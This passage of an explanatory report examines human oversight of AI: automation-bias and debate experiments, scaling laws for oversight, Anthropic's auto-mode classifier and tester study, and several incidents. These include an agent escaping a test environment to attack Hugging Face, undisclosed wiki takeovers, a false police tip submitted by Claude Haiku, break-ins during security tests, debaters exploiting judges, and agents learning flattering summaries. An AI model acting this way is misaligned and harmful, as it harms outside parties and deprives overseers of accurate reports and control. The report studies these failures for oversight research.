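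These people would all judge whether a company or a model was safe enough, rather than approve an agent's individual actions. That is closer to what Green wants than having a caseworker review flags, but they would still have to understand the evidence. An evaluator who relied on a safety assessment written largely by the developer's own AI would face the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which a person has a veto but no good reason to use it.

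### Pressure to relax the rules

A law's text can show that a person must oversee a system, but not that the person will catch mistakes, and lawmakers can change the text. The AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance too expensive.

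The amendments also narrow the duties in places. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the features Article 14 requires. The Commission can limit several requirements, including Article 14, for products covered by other EU laws that give equal protection. Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, but overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

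The European Parliament and Council postponed the requirement because of the cost of compliance, before anyone had tried it. They did not argue that AI had become good enough to run without oversight, so the delay is not evidence that they expect to remove human overseers.

Article 22 of the GDPR had applied for more than seven years when the European Commission proposed changing it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. Member states also seemed reluctant, as an early draft of their compromise left the change out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but they still had to negotiate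 the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission.

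## Experiments on people who check machines

Psychologists were measuring automation bias more than 20 years before lawmakers wrote it into the AI Act. Their experiments give some idea of how many machine errors people catch. Newer experiments test whether debate and other oversight methods help people catch more.

### A flight simulator with an unreliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a very simple simulated aircraft. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

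The flights took a little over an hour and included 100 events. The aid gave a correct instruction for 88, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without an aid overlooked only 0.18 of the same six. The aid made students less vigilant, since the students without it showed that the task was not too hard or too boring to do well.

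The students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which they could have caught by glancing at the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. On average they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Knowing that a machine is unreliable is evidently not enough to make people check it at the right moment. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more of these errors.

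Even so, the aid improved the students' overall performance, from about 84 correct responses without it to 89 with it. Students who had the aid got about 11 more right on the 88 events it handled correctly, and about six fewer right on the 12 it got wrong. The aid would be worth keeping if only total errors mattered, but an overseer is there to catch the machine's errors. If each error on those 12 events did twice as much harm as an error on the other 88, the aid would have done more harm than good.

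The participants were students with ten minutes of practice, not pilots, so Aviation Today (2000) may have overstated the case when it said the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. A second crew member might also catch what the first one misses. Skitka's next study had 48 people work alone and 96 work in pairs, and some received a warning about automation bias or an instruction to verify all of the aid's output. Across all conditions, participants still overlooked an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid missed.

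### When adding a person makes the AI's decisions worse

In the first experiment, the student and the aid together were right about 89 times in 100, only slightly more often than the aid alone, which would have been right 88 times. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether this is typical in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and an AI system each did alone and how well they did together.

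Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. People working with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

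The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

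In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to overrule the machine, while people who are worse at it overrule the machine in the wrong places. If that is right, giving people the final say becomes less useful as AI improves, and scalable oversight is meant for when AI is better than its supervisors. A company checking hotel reviews could raise its accuracy from 69% to 73% by letting the AI decide alone.

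That would be a good reason to remove someone whose job is to improve average accuracy, but a weaker reason to remove someone whose job is to prevent disasters. Suppose a programmer wrongly blocks 30 harmless commands from a coding agent and stops one that would have deleted the company's database. The programmer has lowered the agent's accuracy but was still worth paying. The meta-analysis cannot measure this benefit, because most experiments count every error equally.

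The results also varied widely between experiments, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023. Showing people the AI's explanations or its level of confidence made no significant difference on average. However, a later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right, so they could not learn when to trust the machine. Experiments that gave this feedback tended to have better results, especially if they also showed the AI's explanations. These were comparisons between different experiments, so the feedback may not have caused the difference. Still, giving people feedback may be an inexpensive way to improve results in workplaces where someone eventually finds out the right answer.

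### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Unlike Skitka's students, professionals have expertise to lose. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

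Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021, then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, performed 795 of these examinations in the first period and 648 in the second. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

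At that rate, 1,000 examinations without AI would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients. But patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI only after the tools were in place. The comparison with earlier patients was not randomized, so another change over those months could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Scientific American quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. That would be a lapse of attention, as in Skitka's experiment, and might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

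Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told the magazine that more studies were needed, and he also worked on the next one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which each doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall, such as an adenoma) of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were neither better nor worse than at the start.

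This is evidence against a large and rapid loss of skill, but it does not refute the Polish study. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Both studies covered months of AI use, whereas Bainbridge worried about operators who had spent years monitoring and successors who had never done the job by hand.

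### Debate with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change the minds of judges who start with a mistaken belief. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about and wrote ten specific questions on each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

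The researchers recruited 507 people online as judges for several versions of the experiment. About half had the right general belief about their topic and half had the wrong one. For example, a judge who wrongly believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for them or only concerned exploratory research. Each judge chose an answer before reading the debate and again afterwards.

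Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.028). In a comparison called *consultancy*, a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question the AI. Accuracy there fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

This is encouraging, but the judges still ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates and that 15 more of them were right at the end than at the start. The debate judges also started about ten points below the consultancy group, which left them more room to improve. The final nine-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

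Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned from a debate helped them answer a related question. After the debate about US policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% on the new question, but the increase was not significant. They suggest that the benefit transfers, because judges did about as well on new questions as on debated ones. However, the confidence interval for the difference between the new-question and debated-question groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the benefit transfers.

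Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve the results further. Judges also had some sense of when they were right. Those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, although they made up only 28% of the sample. A developer could therefore act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further review.

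The experiment covered only ten topics, and people might do better or worse on others. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in those fields checked them. The questions were also about simple facts, whereas someone judging whether an AI system is safe would have to follow much longer arguments.

### Debate with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI models. The table compares people with models that received no instructions about what to believe.

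| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, for the worse |

Debate did not help most of the AI judges, but all except Gemma were still far more accurate than people. They had probably learned the facts in training, so debate had little to add. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed models to adopt a general belief that was right half the time. This reduced the accuracy of the five larger models to between 50% and 54% before the debate. Debate raised it to about 60% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not change it significantly for the other three.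 A model told to play a role may not revise its belief as a mistaken person would, so this test is imperfect too.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, had better results with AI judges on a different kind of task. One model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, said whether it thought the answer was right and why. A weaker model then judged the answer. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the first model defend itself, while the other two showed no benefit. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

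The judges in the May study could check the arguments. If a critic claims that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can work through the program with that input. A judge in the October study who reads that US policy restricted supersonic flights can check the claim only against memory and the other side's argument. The critic in May was also free to agree with a correct answer, whereas in October one debater always had to defend a falsehood. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. Debate seems to help an AI judge much more when it provides something the judge can verify than when the judge can only weigh one assertion against another.

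Even checkable arguments helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge did its own checking. For one pair of models, the researchers examined correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's argument instead. Skitka's students similarly followed the aid without looking at the gauges, so replacing human overseers with AI does not automatically remove automation bias.

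Using several AI judges does not necessarily help either. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This is a reason for caution about set-ups like Anthropic's automated researchers, which had their work reviewed by another copy of the same model.

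### Success as a function of the gap

Neither debate study measured systematically what happens as the overseen system pulls further ahead of its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this by treating oversight as a game between two AI models, an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They used Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use, in which the difference between two scores predicts who will win:

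chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

With equal scores, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Each model has a general score, based on how people rate its answers against those of other chatbots, and separate scores for playing overseer and opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with its general score, then level off. In noughts and crosses, for example, skill levels off because two perfect players always draw, however clever they are.

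One study tested oversight in four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify the secret killer among its members. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for sabotage hidden in a program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional laboratory while another guards it. In debate, the judge is the overseer. When the opponent's general score was 400 points higher than the overseer's, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 9.4% in Wargames and 51.7% in debate. Debate's lead is mostly a result of how the games are scored, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time.

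Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers would do better, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. In one of their examples, the final system's general score is 500 points above the first overseer's. The game favours overseers by 200 points when both sides are equally capable, so in a single step the overseer is effectively 300 points behind. With two steps, each overseer faces a system 250 points above itself and is effectively only 50 behind. But every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the chances for each step multiplied together.

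| Steps in the chain | Overseer's position at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 54.8% | 16.4% |

A chain of two steps works best here, though it still fails more than four times in five. Adding a third step makes each step easier, but not by enough to offset the extra chance of failure.

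These calculations assume that the steps are independent, that a system that passes one step can be fully trusted to oversee the next, and that skill keeps rising in a straight line beyond the models tested. If two overseers shared a blind spot, the first one's mistake would make the second one's more likely. In the experiments, the researchers told models to deceive the overseer, and a system that had learned to deceive during training might be better at it. No people took part, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a human overseer would do. But they show how quickly the odds can worsen as the gap grows, and why adding overseers is a limited remedy.

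### What it would cost to remove human judges

An AI judge can read thousands of debates in the time a person needs for one, which is a strong reason to replace people if both are equally accurate. But if people correct their mistakes through debate and weaker models do not, replacing people lowers accuracy. Suppose a developer uses debates to grade 1,000 pieces of an agent's work, and groups of people would grade 65% correctly while an AI judge would grade 55% correctly. Using the AI judge would produce 100 more wrong grades, and training the agent on them would reward bad work or penalise good work 100 more times.

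There is still little evidence that people are better judges than AI models. In the October study, people improved more than most of the models, but the models usually gave more right answers. For questions whose answers are well known, a developer should probably choose the AI judge. People's ability to change their minds would matter more for questions that nobody has answered yet, such as whether a new model is hiding its goals, but neither study tested debate on questions like that.

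A developer could use AI judges for arguments they can check, such as a claimed bug in a program, and have groups of people vote on the rest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge really checks what the critic says. Before removing people, a developer could also give the same debates to both kinds of judge and compare which mistakes each makes. If the AI judge were faster and made fewer serious mistakes, this argument for keeping people would no longer apply.

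### From an hour to several years

Overseers at work face different conditions from the participants in these experiments, so the results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Overseers who learn which of their decisions were wrong might become much better at spotting a system's typical mistakes. But they might also see so few mistakes that they stop looking. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events in about an hour. An overseer whose system fails once in 10,000 decisions might wait months for a failure, and no experiment described here tested whether people can stay alert that long.

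Overseers also develop shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe evidence that experienced programmers treat an agent's written plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People keep these habits because they save time and usually do no harm. A recruited judge who reads one debate has no chance to form them, and has no manager pressing for faster work.

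Fatigue could also change how many checks are worth making. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a theoretical paper, analyses reviewers who accept an AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks. Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule meets ten requirements, but the schedule breaks one of them. A reviewer who makes three checks, picking a requirement at random each time, has a 73% chance of missing the problem, while 30 checks reduce this to 4%. But if the reviewer wrongly sees a problem in one check out of 50, a reviewer making 30 checks would also reject a good schedule about 45% of the time. The best number of checks therefore depends on how often reviewers make mistakes, which may change over a working week and over years in the job.

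The AI also changes over the years. The debaters in the October study were not trained against the people who judged them. Carro and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to win debates before a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A system trained for years on human verdicts might learn which arguments people find hard to resist, and the improvement from debate could then shrink or reverse.

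A study that addressed these problems would follow working overseers for at least two years. The researchers would plant known errors in the AI's work, at different rates for different overseers, and record how many each overseer caught each month. Every few months the overseers would do some of the work without AI, to show whether their skills were fading. Some overseers, chosen at random, would spend a day a week doing the job by hand, which would test one of Bainbridge's remedies. The employer would need to agree to the planted errors and remove any that nobody caught.

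## Human approval in AI agents now in use

Anthropic planted errors of this kind in 2026, though each participant had only one session and saw only one error. It used the results to justify removing a human checkpoint from Claude Code's default settings. The AI system that replaced the checkpoint was still an optional preview about five months earlier.

### From approval prompts to an AI classifier

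Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this default was safe, but users could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop and wait for an answer. To avoid the interruptions, users could run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new tool. They could also use a setting with "dangerously" in its name to turn the prompts off altogether.

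Users who kept the prompts accepted 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company later put the figure at 97%. This does not prove that they were careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of commands.

Users' settings are better evidence that they wanted fewer prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Many users had therefore removed most of the approval requirement before Anthropic changed the default.

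In March 2026 Anthropic offered auto mode as a middle way between approving every action and approving none. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without review, since the user can inspect and undo the edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. It first decides quickly and blocks anything doubtful, then reconsiders the blocked actions at greater length and allows most of them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

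Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A harder test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code), and the agent starts deleting copies on a shared server. The classifier let through about nine of the 52 cases (17%), though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

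Employees had refused some of those 52 actions themselves, so manual approval did sometimes work. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been carefully approving every action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. Carty's semi-automatic switchboard would have kept a person on every call, while auto mode mainly involves a person after repeated blocks.

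Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Large corporate customers still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October it announced that most of its other apps would get the same default. Users can turn approval prompts back on, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

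### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the change was an experiment in which a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

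The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often each caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
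| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers did especially badly on the 116 commands the classifier missed, rejecting six (5%). Some commands were probably hard for both to identify as harmful.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's performance did not change. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, testers who click quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, which would explain part of the decline.

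Fatigue also accounted for the smaller share of the misses. Testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, so frequent breaks alone would probably not have made them good reviewers.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users. They were not working on their own code, and because they knew they were in a study, they may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read the prompts more closely, but would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

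The comparison may also make the classifier look better than it is. The commands were clearly dangerous, and a classifier may do worse on actions whose danger depends on what the user meant. The experiment also did not compare false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This is a minor worry because false alarms were rare in the earlier test on employees' work.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and an agent that people can leave alone is easier to sell. The company reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did a partial outside check by attacking the classifier with artificial examples. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These results support the claim that the classifier is fairly good, but they aren't evidence of how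 badly people do.

A comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 also favored auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged. For example, if each mode produced six harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%.

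### Where people still say no

Users rejected only 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command. Someone who wants a login page can see from a plan that the agent would build a new password system when the company already has one, but may have no idea whether the fortieth command in a session is correct.

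Many users probably rejected plans that were safe but not what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. Nobody planted dangerous steps to test whether users would notice them. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Still, the difference suggests that people use a checkpoint more when it concerns something they understand and care about.

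Some programmers who use auto mode still check certain actions themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives examples from three companies. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a similar tool in which a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Zhou now uses auto mode for all his coding, often with three or four sessions at once, but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health does not let the agent send messages to other people without approval. Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure.

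Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they don't show how common such habits are. But they suggest that it is reasonable to keep the checkpoint where a mistake would affect other people or be hard to undo. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. A person or a classifier would still have to identify those actions, but a checkpoint on them alone would interrupt people only about eight times in 1,000 actions, and they might read each request more carefully than if they had to approve all 1,000.

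People also still review finished work. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. If an engineer must approve them before the company's main code can change, the system still waits for a person, but later in the process. That review could catch a bug, but it could not undo a message the agent had sent to a customer overnight.

### Are experienced users still watching?

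Before auto mode existed, Anthropic studied how people's use of Claude Code changed with practice. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

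Anthropic's explanation is that a beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The company calls this "some form of active monitoring".

The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, pointing out that experienced users gave the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. On this reading, people have mostly stopped supervising, because turning off approvals removes a check on every action and the extra interruptions come to only four in every 100 turns.

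In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. These interruptions show that users were paying attention at those moments, but many had little to do with preventing harm. When users don't interrupt, they may be watching a turn that is going well, or they may not be watching at all.

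The experienced users were also unusually active. The figures for unprompted sessions cover users who signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the old default pushed beginners towards approving each action. Some experienced users may monitor the agent well while others have stopped looking.

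A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions gives modest support to the more favourable reading. When users knew more about the subject, the agent did more work per instruction and sessions succeeded more often, so heavy delegation was not simply a sign of poor understanding. But the analysis counted a session as successful when there was evidence, such as passing tests, that the user had achieved the goal, and code with a security flaw can still pass its tests.

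In the February study, people were less involved in harder tasks. Actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface showed some human involvement 87% of the time in the simplest tasks and 67% of the time in complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Each question gives a person a chance to step in, since the agent waits for the answer. But the agent decides when to ask, so it has no reason to stop if it confidently misunderstands a task.

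Anthropic used these findings to argue that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action, because such a rule would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its later experiment with testers supports it. Anthropic wants the law to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. That is a sensible standard, but the February study did not measure whether users met it, because it counted interruptions and not the serious mistakes that users failed to interrupt.

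### Three agent-workdays for each human one

Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, which is possible because many agents run at the same time. The figure doesn't measure how much useful research they did.

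Researchers must spread their attention thinly across the agents' work. A researcher who spent the whole day watching agents could give each hour of the agents' work about 19 minutes. One who spent two hours a day supervising could give it just under five. Researchers can save time by reading only the results, but then they can catch only the mistakes that show up there.

Between January and July 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents completed the rest, a large minority, without human intervention. OpenAI concluded that agents still needed "significant human steering", especially on complex work. An intervention might have been anything from stopping a bad experiment to telling the agent where to find a file, so the share of tasks with interventions is better evidence that agents needed help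 than that people were catching dangerous mistakes.

Agents were also replacing some of the ways researchers learned from one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues fix experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped the sessions. This saves time, but some researchers may have learned in those sessions how the systems fail, which overseers need to know.

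### Finding problems afterwards

When people cannot approve each action, they can still look for problems later and stop the system before it causes more. For example, OpenAI paused training because one of its agents had left a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI made its research environments more secure, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring. Most of the computing power that its Astra-class models used in reinforcement learning experiments over this period went to testing the new protections. Some work then resumed under stronger controls, while other work stayed on hold. People had noticed a problem and stopped an expensive process to change it, but too late for Hugging Face.

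The public also depends on companies to report what they find. In early September, according to Fortune, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent the police a false tip. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the scene. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

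The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. The police did not explain why, so this may have been luck. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A human checkpoint before each submission would have held the tip until someone reviewed it, although a reviewer approving hundreds of harmless forms might have let it through.

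Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This removed the risk, since a model without web access cannot submit a form online.

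Searches of old records can also miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search left out some relevant transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside testing organisation, and found a fourth incident, from January.

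Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. At one minute per transcript, a human review of the 9.2 million would have taken about 77 years of full-time work. At this scale, checking afterwards depends on AI as much as checking beforehand does. People decide which records to search and what to search for, and Anthropic's first search failed at that step.

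### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem will get worse because people lose skill in the way Bainbridge described, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users also have to do two jobs at once. A programmer who wants to finish a feature is supposed to look for reasons to stop the agent building it.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in training. Suppose an agent can summarise a change to a program either by listing three things that might be wrong or by saying that everything works. A tired user approves the change more quickly after reading the second summary. If the developer counts approvals as successes when it trains the next model, that model learns to write more summaries like the second. Users then get less information about possible problems and approve changes even more quickly.

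There is good evidence for part of this argument. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, and experiments like Skitka's had already shown automation bias. The evidence that using agents damages people's underlying skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers' own accounts and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help, while the studies of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies gave mixed results. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and it becomes less likely if developers train models on feedback from AI instead of people, although this would remove one way for people to correct the models.

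The paper proposes six groups of remedies, all of which have costs:

| Remedy | Example for a coding agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
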